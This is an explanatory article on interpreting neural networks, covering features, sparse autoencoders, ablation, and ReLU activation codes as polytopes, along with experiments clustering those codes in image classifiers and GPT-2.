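# Interpreting neural networks through activation patterns across several layers

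## What one layer's activation vector shows and what it leaves out

A neural network is a mathematical function made of simple steps arranged in layers. For a given input, each layer computes a list of numbers, called its activation vector, from the previous layer's list and passes it on to the next layer. The constants in these computations are called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of weights until the network's outputs fit the data. Because nobody chooses the weights by hand, nobody knows in advance what the numbers in an activation vector stand for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying how activations and weights produce the network's behavior.

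Most of this work studies a network one layer at a time. Researchers collect a layer's activation vectors over many inputs and look for structure in them. This works well for learning what information the layer holds, but less well for learning how the network arrived at that information, because the computation runs through many layers. Some researchers have therefore proposed units of description that span several layers. The one-layer picture comes first here because readers need it to understand what those units add.

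### Layers, gates and the residual stream

The simplest kind of layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b (the biases) and applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result. A standard choice for that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

a = ReLU(Wx + b)

Each entry of a is the output of one neuron, or unit. If a unit's weighted sum is above zero, the unit passes the sum on. Otherwise it outputs zero. This on or off state, written 1 or 0, is the unit's gate. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes the same thing geometrically. Each unit divides the space of possible inputs in two along a flat boundary. The unit's weights set the boundary's tilt, and its bias sets the position. Without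 the nonlinearity, stacking layers would have little point, because a chain of purely linear layers is equivalent to a single matrix.

Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token. Each layer "reads" from this vector by multiplying it by a weight matrix, and "writes" to it by adding the result of its computation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers affect one another only through it.

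A standard transformer layer has two blocks, an attention block followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. If h is the residual stream going in, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer.

Attention moves information between tokens. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give each token it can attend to. These weights are called the attention pattern. The head then uses them to mix information from those tokens and adds the result to the stream. One set of matrices determines the pattern, and another determines what the head copies. With the pattern held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the stream, which matters for later methods.

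The MLP block handles each token's vector separately:

MLP(h) = W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁ usually maps the vector to a much larger layer, often with four times as many units as the stream has dimensions. The ReLU gates are in this layer, and W₂ maps the result back to the size of the stream.

Because every block only adds to the stream, the stream at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this as central to mechanistic interpretability because it lets researchers split a computation into contributions from separate components. Transformers also rescale the stream before each block (layer normalization), which complicates the split, but analysts usually treat the rescaling as a constant factor for any one input. Many current models, including Llama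 3, use smoother functions than ReLU in their MLP blocks, so for those models a gate that is exactly 1 or 0 is a simplification.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a word being plural or an image containing a wheel. The standard view is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activation vectors, and that how far a vector extends along that direction gives the feature's strength. This is more general than the idea that each neuron stands for one feature. When several features are present, their directions add up. A classic example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen".

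Under the linear representation hypothesis, the activation vector is a linear function of the features, but the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts have linear representations, from a strong version, in which all do. They report that the strong version is false for some models.

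Whether individual neurons deserve special attention depends on the part of the network. One could rotate the residual stream's whole space, adjust the surrounding matrices to match, and get a network that behaves identically, so no single coordinate there has a particular meaning. In the middle of an MLP block, ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, which makes features more likely to line up with neurons.

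Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they activate for several unrelated things, so we can infer rather little about the input from knowing that one of them is active. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in an image classifier that activates for cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that activates for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

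The leading explanation is superposition. A space with d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can use these extra directions to represent more features than it has dimensions, but the features then interfere with each other, so when one is active, others look slightly active too. This interference is limited because most features are absent from most inputs, so they are seldom active together, and because ReLU thresholds can remove small amounts of interference.

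A vector can represent more features than it has entries, as long as features that interfere with each other are rarely active together. Suppose a vector has two entries and represents five features, whose directions (all of length 1) are evenly spaced around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1, the readings along the two neighboring directions are 0.31, and the readings along the two far ones are −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying ReLU leaves 0.69 for the active feature and zero for the other four. But if two features that are not neighbors are both active with strength 1, each has a reading of only 0.19, which becomes zero after the same steps, while the inactive feature between them is left with 0.31.

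Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, even though superposition would produce them. Bricken and colleagues show this with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. The model handles four equally likely features that never occur together, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction error (measured as cross-entropy) is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the error falls to about 0.7. Training would therefore favor a neuron that fires for two features, even though nothing is in superposition.

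### Extracting features with a sparse autoencoder

If features are directions that outnumber the dimensions, someone has to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild one layer's activation vector x from a few active features. Its encoder computes how strongly each feature is present, and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

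f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + Df

E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices, b and c are biases, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each entry of f is the activation of one learned feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. f usually has several times as many entries as x. Bricken and colleagues, for instance, focus mainly on a dictionary of 4,096 features for a layer with 512 neurons.

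Recovering 4,096 numbers from 512 is impossible in general. It becomes feasible only if nearly all of the 4,096 are zero, so training has to push for sparsity as well as accuracy. The standard objective is to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where the first term measures the reconstruction error and the second penalizes the total activation of the features, with λ setting the balance between them. What one would really like to penalize is the number of active features, whose average over inputs goes by the name L0. But a count changes in jumps and gives the training algorithm no slope to follow, so the sum stands in for it. The columns of D typically have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could make the penalty tiny by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to compensate, without becoming any sparser.

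After training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. The label is a hypothesis, and in a sense the feature is too. Barez and colleagues advise treating an SAE's features as one valid approximate decomposition, because different sets of features can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

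### What a single layer does not show

Even if the SAE gave a short, accurate list of the features present at one layer for every input, the list would leave several things out.

One layer's activation vector doesn't show how the network computed the features in it. In an image model, for example, a "car" feature might switch on when earlier layers have found both a wheel and a windshield, or when they have found either. On a picture that shows both, the two mechanisms can produce the same activation vector. Sharkey and colleagues list this among the main limits of decomposing activations, because the method breaks down what goes into and comes out of a mechanism, while the mechanism itself lies in the weights and nonlinearities. Working out the mechanism from the activations takes further analysis.

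The vector also shows little about thresholds. A ReLU unit outputs zero whether its sum was −0.01 or −50, so the output hides how close the unit came to switching on. A late layer's vector also doesn't record which earlier units were active, and different sets of active units can produce the same vector. Black and colleagues raise a related problem for the view that a vector's direction carries its meaning and its length only the strength. On that view, doubling a vector should leave its meaning unchanged, but in a ReLU network it may not. Suppose the next layer has two units that compute ReLU(s) and ReLU(s − 2) from a feature of strength s. At s = 1 they output (1, 0). At s = 4 they output (4, 2), which points in a different direction because the second unit is now active. A feature direction is therefore reliable only within some range of strengths, and the direction alone does not show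 what that range is.

One layer's activations also don't show whether a feature found there is the same as one found at another layer. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, distinguish local features, which belong to one layer or a narrow band of layers, from global features, which several layers build together or which persist across many. Separate SAEs at each layer cannot represent a global feature as a single feature. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, give a hypothetical example in which two features are present in the residual stream across five layers, and the network combines them into a third, which is present in the last three. Per-layer SAEs would count these three features as 13, because they list a feature again at every layer where it appears, and many of the connections between the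 13 would show only that a feature had persisted.

Matching copies of a feature across layers is hard because it isn't clear what should count as a match. Two features could count as the same if they point in the same direction at both layers, or if they activate on the same inputs. These tests can give different results because a network may carry a feature forward while changing the direction that represents it.

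### Units that span several layers

Three multi-layer objects are meant to capture some of what one layer's activation vector leaves out. An activation code is the list of gate values, each 1 or 0, for all the units in a chosen run of layers on one input. A path is a chain of connected units or components from an input to an output, and under suitable conditions the output can be written as a sum with one term per path. A feature shared across layers is a single learned unit that represents the same property at several layers, as in the crosscoders that Lindsey and colleagues introduced.

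Activation codes, paths and shared features are different kinds of object. An activation code is a pattern of gates that can be read exactly from a ReLU network by running it. A path is a route through the weights, and it exists whether or not a particular input uses it. A shared feature is an approximation learned by training a second model, and a different training run could yield a different set of features. Approximation error is therefore a concern for shared features but not for codes. The difficulty with codes and paths is that there are so many of them.

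### Ablation, and what it means for effects to add

To claim that any of these units matters, researchers need to intervene. The basic intervention is ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component's activity and letting the rest of the network run as usual. With M as some measure of the output, such as the score a language model gives to the correct next word, the effect of a component S on an input is

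effect of S = M(normal run) − M(run with S overwritten)

The replacement value might be zero, the component's average activation, or its activation on a different input. The choice affects the result because the experiment measures the difference between what the component did and what it would have done with that replacement value.

Now take two units, A and B, in the same layer. Their effects add if ablating both changes the output by the sum of the two separate changes. Whatever part of the joint effect this sum does not account for is the interaction:

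interaction = effect of A and B together − effect of A − effect of B

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) sorts the ways components combine into ADDER, AND and OR, named after logic gates (a different sense of "gate" from the on or off state of a ReLU unit). The table uses simple arithmetic to show how each would look under ablation. A and B both have activity 1, and ablating either one sets its activity to 0.

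| How the output depends on A and B | Normal output | Effect of A | Effect of B | Effect of both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADDER: A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AND: ReLU(A + B − 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| OR: the smaller of A + B and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The OR case is the more misleading one in practice. Ablating either unit alone leaves the output unchanged, so someone who tests one unit at a time may conclude that both are irrelevant, even though ablating both removes the output. In the AND case, ablating either one removes the whole output, so the separate effects add up to twice the output.

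Blocks add their outputs to the residual stream, and that sum is exact for a given run. The effects of ablating blocks may not add, however, because ablating an early block changes the input to every later block, which can change their gates and attention patterns. If the ablations leave all later gates, attention patterns and normalization factors unchanged, the rest of the computation is linear, and the effects of two units in the same layer on the output scores add exactly. Even then, adding the effects of units in different layers can count part of an effect twice. If unit A influences the output partly through unit B, the effect of A already includes some of the effect of B.

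## Binary codes for which units are on across several layers

If each unit in a ReLU network is fixed as on or off, the network has no nonlinearity left, so all its layers reduce to one matrix and one vector of constants. An input's activation code records which units are on, so it determines which matrix and constants apply to that input.

A network with two inputs and four units is small enough to work through completely:

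h₁ = ReLU(x₁)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂)

k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1.5)

k₂ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

y = 2k₁ + k₂

Its code lists the gates in the order h₁, h₂, k₁, k₂. For the input (2, 1), the first layer outputs 2 and 1, and the second-layer sums are 1.5 and 1. All four units are on, so the code is 1111 and y = 2 × 1.5 + 1 = 4. For the input (1, 2), the second-layer sums are 1.5 and −1. k₂ is off, so the code is 1110 and y = 3.

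### How the layers cut up the input space

A unit switches on or off where its weighted sum is zero. These points form a line with two inputs, a plane with three, and a higher-dimensional flat surface with more. In the small network, h₁ switches at the vertical axis and h₂ at the horizontal axis, so they divide the input space into four quarters, each with its own pair of gates. A wider layer has more boundaries, which divide the space into polytopes, some of which extend to infinity.

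The boundaries of second-layer units are flat in the space of first-layer outputs but can bend in the input space. The unit k₁ switches where h₁ + h₂ = 1.5. Where both inputs are positive, this is the slanted line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5. Where x₂ is negative, h₂ is zero and the boundary becomes the vertical line x₁ = 1.5. Where x₁ is negative, it becomes the horizontal line x₂ = 1.5. The boundary of k₁ is therefore one continuous line with two corners, at (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5), where it meets the first layer's boundaries. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that for nearly all choices of weights, a later unit's boundary is flat inside each polytope of the earlier layers, so it can bend only at an earlier unit's boundary. The boundary of k₂ runs down the diagonal x₁ = x₂ to the origin, then bends to follow the negative half of the vertical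 axis, where h₁ also switches.

Each polytope is convex even though the boundaries can bend, which means that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Inside a polytope, all earlier gates are constant, so a linear inequality in the input determines whether each unit is on or off. The set of points that satisfy several linear inequalities is always convex.

### One affine map for each code

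An affine map multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant vector. To write down the map that belongs to a code, put the gates of each layer on the diagonal of a matrix D, with zeros everywhere else. Multiplying by D keeps the sums of the units that are on and erases the others, which is what ReLU does for that input. A network with two hidden layers and output weights V then becomes

y = V D₂(W₂ D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂)

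and multiplying out gives y = Ax + c, with

A = V D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁

c = V D₂(W₂ D₁ b₁ + b₂)

In the small network, W₁ is the identity matrix, b₁ is zero, W₂ has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), b₂ is (−1.5, 0) and V is (2, 1). For the code 1111, both D matrices are identity matrices, so A = (3, 1) and c = −3. For 1110, D₂ has diagonal (1, 0), which removes k₂ and leaves A = (2, 2) and c = −3. The table lists every code that occurs.

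| Code | Where it applies | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| 1111 | x₁ > x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 | 3x₁ + x₂ − 3 |
| 1110 | x₂ ≥ x₁ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3 |
| 1101 | x₁ > x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5 | x₁ − x₂ |
| 1100 | x₂ ≥ x₁ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5 | 0 |
| 1011 | x₁ > 1.5 and x₂ ≤ 0 | 3x₁ − 3 |
| 1001 | 0 < x₁ ≤ 1.5 and x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ |
| 0110 | x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ > 1.5 | 2x₂ − 3 |
| 0100 | x₁ ≤ 0 and 0 < x₂ ≤ 1.5 | 0 |
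| 0000 | x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 |

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, derive the same kind of formula for any activation function made of straight pieces. Their code gives the number of the piece each unit is on, instead of a 0 or 1. They use the entries of A to explain a network's classifications. These explanations are exact and are the same for every input in a polytope, which other methods of explaining single predictions do not guarantee. They can still be hard to read, because for an image classifier A has one coefficient per pixel for each class.

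The code can also change when the input is scaled. Shrinking (2, 1) to (0.8, 0.4) leaves its direction unchanged, but the sum at k₁ falls from 1.5 to −0.3. The code becomes 1101 and the output is 0.4, whereas a linear network would give 1.6. The change happens at (1, 0.5), where the sum at k₁ is zero. Scaling (2, 1) up never changes the code. The inequalities for a polytope give the range of scales over which one map applies.

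### A region and a route

Black and colleagues point out that the string of gates, which they call a "spline code", identifies both a region and a route through the layers. It identifies a region because all inputs with that code lie in one polytope, and a route because it shows which units pass a signal on. For (1, 2), with code 1110, both inputs reach the output only through k₁, and for (0.8, 0.4), with code 1101, only through k₂. Usually a code leaves many paths open, and one can expand the output further into a sum with one term per open path.

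A code can start at any layer. The gates of k₁ and k₂ alone divide the space of first-layer outputs with straight lines, because the code includes no earlier units that could bend them. Similarly, a code for layers 5 to 8 identifies a region of layer 5's input space and shows which units are on from layer 5 through layer 8. The starting layer affects the number of regions. Black and colleagues drew a two-dimensional slice through the 40,768-dimensional input space of a late layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, using the boundaries of all units from that layer to the output. Even this slice contained a great many polytopes, and starting from an earlier layer would have added many more.

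On either reading, the code leaves out how far each sum is from zero. For example, the inputs (2, 1) and (20, 1) both have the code 1111, but their outputs are 4 and 58.

### When similar codes have similar maps

The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of gates in which they differ. The codes 1111 and 1110 are at distance 1, and their maps differ by x₁ − x₂, which is what k₂ adds to the output when it is on. In any ReLU network, if two codes differ only in one unit's gate, their maps differ by that unit's sum multiplied by the weight with which its output reaches the network's output. The sum is zero on the unit's boundary, so the two maps agree there and almost agree nearby.

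Black and colleagues therefore expect polytopes with similar codes to have similar maps, as long as no unit has unusually large weights. Suppose the last line of the small network were y = 2k₁ + 100k₂. The codes 1111 and 1110 would still differ in one gate, but their maps would be 102x₁ − 98x₂ − 3 and 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3. Conversely, 1100 and 0000 differ in two gates, yet both give an output of zero. Hamming distance weighs every gate equally, so it is a rough guide to how similar two maps are. Comparing the matrices would be more accurate but take more computation.

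Hamming distance also approximates how many boundaries lie between two inputs. Liu, Cole and colleagues (2023) state in *ReLU Neural Networks, Polyhedral Decompositions, and Persistent Homology* that two polytopes share a face only if their codes differ in exactly one gate. This is strictly true only when no two units switch at the same place. In the small network, crossing from 1001 to 0000 flips both h₁ and k₂, because the sum at k₂ equals h₁ when h₂ is off. A slight change to the bias of k₂ would separate the two boundaries. Liu and colleagues could also detect topological features, such as loops, of the surface that sample points came from, using only the Hamming distances between the points' codes.

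### How many codes occur

Four gates allow 2⁴ = 16 codes, but only nine occur in the small network. For example, if h₁ is on and h₂ is off, the sum at k₂ must be positive, which rules out the codes 1000 and 1010.

Geometry limits the number even in a single layer. In a blog post, the trading firm Jane Street gives the example of eight units with two inputs. Eight lines can divide a plane into at most 37 pieces, so of the 256 conceivable codes at least 219 never occur. With m units and n inputs, the number of pieces is

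C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,n)

for boundaries in general position, where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of m. This is roughly mⁿ/n! when there are many more units than inputs. When there are at least as many inputs as units, all 2ᵐ codes occur.

Adding layers quickly raises the maximum number of polytopes. Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, give an example with two inputs and three units per layer. The first layer makes seven polytopes, and the second can cut each into at most seven, giving at most 49 in total. If every layer multiplied the count like this, the number of polytopes would grow exponentially with depth.

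Hanin and Rolnick asked how many polytopes there are for typical weights. They proved that, under certain conditions on the network's gradients and biases, the average number of polytopes per unit volume of input space is at most

(TN)ⁿ / n!

where N is the total number of units, n is the number of inputs (no larger than N) and T is a constant that depends on those conditions. Networks at initialization meet the conditions. Depth does not appear in the formula, which suggests that three layers of 32 units should have about as many polytopes as one layer of 96.

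Training could in principle change this, so they trained networks with three layers of 32 units to memorize random labels for points in a plane, a task on which more polytopes should help. The estimate for such a network, leaving out the constant, is 96²/2 = 4,608. The networks started with about that many polytopes, and training increased the number by at most a small factor, leaving it far below the 2⁹⁶ (about 8 × 10²⁸) conceivable codes. The result was similar for networks of the same size trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The number of polytopes along a straight line through the input space stayed close to 96, even when some of the training labels were random.

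Bent boundaries help explain why the counts stay low. A straight line can cross each unit's boundary only once in a single-layer network, but several times in a deeper network, where boundaries can bend. On the line from (−1, 2) to (2, −1) in the small network, k₁ starts on, switches off and then switches on again. To reach an exponential count, many units would have to switch back and forth like this many times. Their sums would have to either swing over a wide range or oscillate narrowly around exactly the right threshold. Random weights rarely produce either pattern, and gradient-based training seems to have trouble finding weights that do.

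These counts are low only for slices with few dimensions. When a network's number of units, N, is no larger than its number of inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's bound becomes 2ᴺ per unit volume, which is uninformative because N units have only 2ᴺ possible on/off codes. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, far more than the 96 units in their networks, so the bound does not show that the full input space contains few polytopes. Their proof also does not cover convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights at many positions.

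Hanin and Rolnick also distinguish polytopes from linear regions, which are the regions where the network computes a single affine function. The codes 1100, 0100 and 0000 all give y = 0, so their three polytopes form one linear region, which isn't convex. The small network has nine polytopes but seven linear regions. For most weights the two counts are close, which is perhaps why many papers use the terms interchangeably.

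For a small network, a program can find every code. Liu and colleagues describe a method that starts from one input's code, uses linear programming to find which gates correspond to actual faces of that code's polytope, flips each of those gates to get the codes of neighboring polytopes, and repeats. They consider all such methods hopeless for today's large networks. For those networks, researchers can only collect the codes that their data produce, at most one per input.

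### A graph of layer-by-layer patterns

Two inputs are more likely to have the same gates in one layer than in every layer. In *Investigating the Compositional Structure Of Deep Neural Networks*, Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2020) build a graph from these partial matches. Each node is a pattern of gates that at least one input in a dataset produces in a given layer. An edge connects two patterns in consecutive layers if some input produces both, so each input traces a path from the first layer to the last.

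In the small network, the inputs (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0.8, 0.4) all pass through node 11 in the first layer, then go to nodes 11, 10 and 01 respectively in the second. The input (2, −1) passes through node 10 in the first layer, then joins (2, 1) at second-layer node 11. From there on the network treats the two alike, although their complete maps differ.

Craighero and colleagues use the graph to cluster inputs, working backward from the last layer. They first group the inputs that share a last-layer pattern. If the network assigns different labels within a group, they split the group by the pattern in the layer before, and continue through earlier layers as long as the splits make the labels more uniform. They tested this on MNIST with three networks of five layers each. The clusters averaged three to five images, but the largest held up to 2,000. Most images that the networks misclassified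 ended up in clusters of their own, as did many that a network had classified correctly at some point in training and later got wrong.

The method splits a group only when its predicted labels disagree, which tends to happen near the borders between classes, where errors are also more common. Some link between small clusters and errors would therefore appear even if the patterns carried little meaning of their own. Researchers have tested separately whether the patterns are meaningful.

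### Splines and soft gates

The term "spline code" comes from approximation theory, where an affine spline is a function made of flat pieces. Fitting one normally means choosing both the pieces and the regions where they apply. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, describe networks with a kind of spline that avoids the second choice by always taking the largest of several affine functions:

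s(x) = maxᵣ (aᵣ · x + bᵣ)

The slopes aᵣ and offsets bᵣ then determine the regions. A ReLU unit has two pieces, 0 and w · x + b, and its gate shows which is larger. A layer is a set of these splines side by side, and a network is a composition of layers. The account also covers max-pooling (which keeps the largest of several values), convolutional networks and residual connections. In a classifier, each row of A acts as a template for one class. The network takes the inner product of the input with each template, as a linear classifier would, but the templates change with the code.

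More recent work still relies on this theory. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) presents it as a general account of deep networks, in which polytopes tile the input space. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) restates the theory's central theorem, that such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex polytopes and is affine on each.

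Smooth activation functions don't have separate pieces, so a unit has no exact moment of switching. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, handle this by replacing each gate with a probability. If a unit's sum is u, its two pieces are 0 and u, and the probability of the second is

σ(u) = eᵘ / (1 + eᵘ)

Weighting the pieces by their probabilities gives an output of u σ(u), the activation function called SiLU. Adding a parameter for the steepness of σ gives another, called swish. According to Black and colleagues, Balestriero and Baraniuk's framework also covers GELU, which multiplies u by the probability that a standard normal variable is below u. A sum of 1.5 has a soft gate of 0.82 under SiLU and 0.93 under GELU, while a sum of −0.3 has soft gates of 0.43 and 0.38.

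Soft gates carry information that binary gates lack, because a value near 0.5 means the unit is close to its threshold. But they vary continuously, so there is no finite list of codes and no region in which all inputs share one. The affine map built from the soft gates for an input gives the right output for that input, but it doesn't correctly predict the effect of a small change to it. For example, at a sum of 1.5, the SiLU gate is 0.82 but the slope of the function is 1.04, because the gate itself rises with the sum. With ReLU, the gate and the slope are equal everywhere except at the threshold. Rounding the soft gates to 0 or 1 would give a binary code, but the polytopes would then describe the network only approximately.

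### Why attention has no simple code

Attention causes a harder problem. A head's output for token i is a weighted sum

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ is what the head copies from token j. The weights aᵢⱼ come from a softmax, which takes the exponential of a score for each token and divides by the total. Every weight is positive, so there is no threshold at which a token drops out. The weights also depend on the input, and so do the vectors vⱼ. A ReLU gate multiplies a unit's sum by a number that is constant within a polytope, but attention multiplies two quantities that both vary from one input to the next. The result is generally not affine in any region, however small. Black and colleagues left the extension of their approach to transformers as an open question.

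The difficulty disappears if there is only one token, because its attention weight is always 1. In *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Ma and Wolfinger (2026) start from this case and treat the transformer as piecewise linear, with regions that each layer subdivides further. When a second token is added, attention can move the first region's successor vectors into parts of the space that the single-token computation would not have reached, which they describe as hopping from one tree of regions to another.

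Su and Liu use a different simplification, in which each head attends only to the token with the highest score. If the vectors that the head compares queries against (its keys) stay fixed, this divides the space of possible queries into flat-sided cells, one for each token that can win. The index of the winning token then acts as a gate. With N tokens and H heads, a layer has at most on the order of Nᴴ combinations of winners. Su and Liu show that an ordinary softmax gives the most weight to the same token, and that away from the cell boundaries its output approaches that of the simplified version exponentially fast as the softmax becomes sharper. In a real transformer, though, the keys come from the same text as the queries, so the cells change with the context. And when a head spreads its weight over many tokens, the winning token's index leaves out most of what the head copies.

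## What experiments with activation codes have found

Every ReLU network has activation codes, even an untrained one with random weights. Codes help with interpretation only if inputs with similar codes also resemble each other in a way people can recognize. Researchers have tested this on image classifiers since at least 2014, and more recently on language models.

### Codes in small image classifiers

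Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers on MNIST and recorded the 1,000-gate code of its last hidden layer for each of the 10,000 test images. They plotted the codes in two dimensions using t-SNE, which tries to keep similar items close together. The points formed ten clusters, one for each digit. Codes from the same layer of an untrained network showed no structure. The plot also revealed some of the trained network's mistakes, such as 4s misclassified as 9s, because their codes lay in the wrong cluster.

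Srivastava and colleagues measured how much information about the digit the codes held by giving each test image the most common label among the training images with the closest codes. This nearest-neighbor method made 158 errors, compared with 161 for the network. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they used a network whose units output the largest of several sums, so its code recorded which sum was largest. Nearest neighbors on these codes had an error rate of 43.6%, only about two percentage points higher than the 41.4% for nearest neighbors on the sums themselves. The network's error rate was 34.5%.

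These codes all came from the last hidden layer, which feeds directly into the class scores. Training pushes images of the same class toward similar activations there, so their similar gates are not very surprising. The results show that gates keep most of the class information. They do not show that gates can be used to work out how earlier layers produced that information.

### Clustering codes in InceptionV1 and GPT-2

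Black and colleagues ran the first large test in 2022, using InceptionV1 and GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer OpenAI language model. They treat a feature as a group of nearby polytopes with similar affine maps. On this view, a direction with several meanings should pass through several groups of polytopes, each with a single meaning.

They looked for such groups with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters of points and leaves out isolated ones. They ran GPT-2 Small on text from the Pile, a large public dataset, and treated each sampled token as one point. They clustered the activation vectors from MLP blocks, and separately clustered the codes by Hamming distance. GPT-2 uses GELU, so its codes amount to soft gates rounded to 0 or 1.

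Judging by the examples in each cluster, most clusters of activations seemed to have a single meaning. InceptionV1 had clusters for particular kinds of animals, and GPT-2 had clusters for DNA sequences and, in later layers, for specific emotional states. Clustering the codes gave similar results. In an early layer of GPT-2, one cluster of codes contained "http" and "https", and in a later layer, another contained different terms for the patients in a medical trial. Although a code contains no magnitudes, its thousands of gates together confine the activations to a small region.

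Four of the published clusters come from codes that span several layers of GPT-2, whose layers are numbered 0 to 11. Codes for layers 9 to 11 produced two clusters, one of references to figures and tables and one of words followed by commas. Codes for layers 8 to 11 produced a cluster of decimal points, and codes for layers 7 to 11 produced one of time spans. Multi-layer codes can therefore yield recognizable groups, but four examples don't show whether these codes do so better than single-layer codes or the activations themselves.

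Black and colleagues then compared clusters with directions, using codes from layer 4 alone. They applied non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates a set of activation vectors as sums of a few directions with no negative entries or weights, and extracted 64 directions. For each direction, they found the activations with the highest cosine similarity to it, a measure that ignores length, and checked which clusters those activations belonged to. If a direction's meaning changed with length, its closest activations should have come from clusters with different meanings.

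The directions found by non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) appeared largely monosemantic (each had one meaning) in both GPT-2 and InceptionV1, even though many individual neurons were polysemantic. This favors the rival view that features are directions. Black and colleagues accept that some directions keep their meaning across all the polytopes of a layer, and note that their own account allows for this.

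Neel Nanda, a coauthor of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, questioned the clustering evidence in comments on the forum version of the work. Lee Sharkey, one of the work's two lead authors, explained that they had clustered whole vectors, which covered all 3,072 units of an MLP's hidden layer in GPT-2 and all the channels at one image position in InceptionV1. Nanda replied that he would expect a model to give similar inputs similar vectors. He said stronger evidence would come from taking a single direction that seemed polysemantic, measuring only how far each activation extended along it, and finding that these values formed clusters with one meaning each.

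*Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, an earlier study by Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), supports Nanda's point. They applied HDBSCAN to activation values from single layers of image classifiers, without using polytopes, and also found interpretable groups, including similar clusters of sulphur butterflies in two different networks.

### Boundaries between classes

If networks use thresholds to keep features from interfering, polytope boundaries should be more common between inputs with different meanings. Black and colleagues therefore predicted that InceptionV1 would have denser boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. They measured density as

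density = (Hamming distance between two codes) / (distance between the two activation vectors)

The division matters because the activations of images from different classes tend to be farther apart, so more boundaries would lie between them even if the boundaries were evenly spread.

Boundaries were denser between classes than within them in the trained network, but not in an untrained one. The gap was small but statistically very clear, at almost 15 times its standard error (t(1873.3) = −14.7). It grew in layers closer to the output, as one would expect if early layers represent lines and curves that two pictures of dogs need not share.

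They also moved step by step along an arc from one image's activation vector to another's, using codes that ran from the starting layer to the output. In an example from an early layer, boundaries were densest in the middle of the arc, where the predicted class changed several times, but they describe this trend as relatively weak. They suggest that the density rises in early layers because activations halfway between two images are unlike those that real images produce. If so, some dense boundaries separate normal activations from abnormal ones rather than one meaning from another.

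### Scaling an activation vector

The scaling experiment tested whether polytope boundaries show how far an activation vector can be scaled before its meaning changes. Black and colleagues took the activation vector that an image produced in a hidden layer of InceptionV1, multiplied it by a range of factors, and ran the remaining layers on each result. At some scales the network predicted a different class. For example, scaling up the activations for an image of a cougar changed the prediction to cheetah. Black and colleagues expected these changes where the vector crossed many boundaries.

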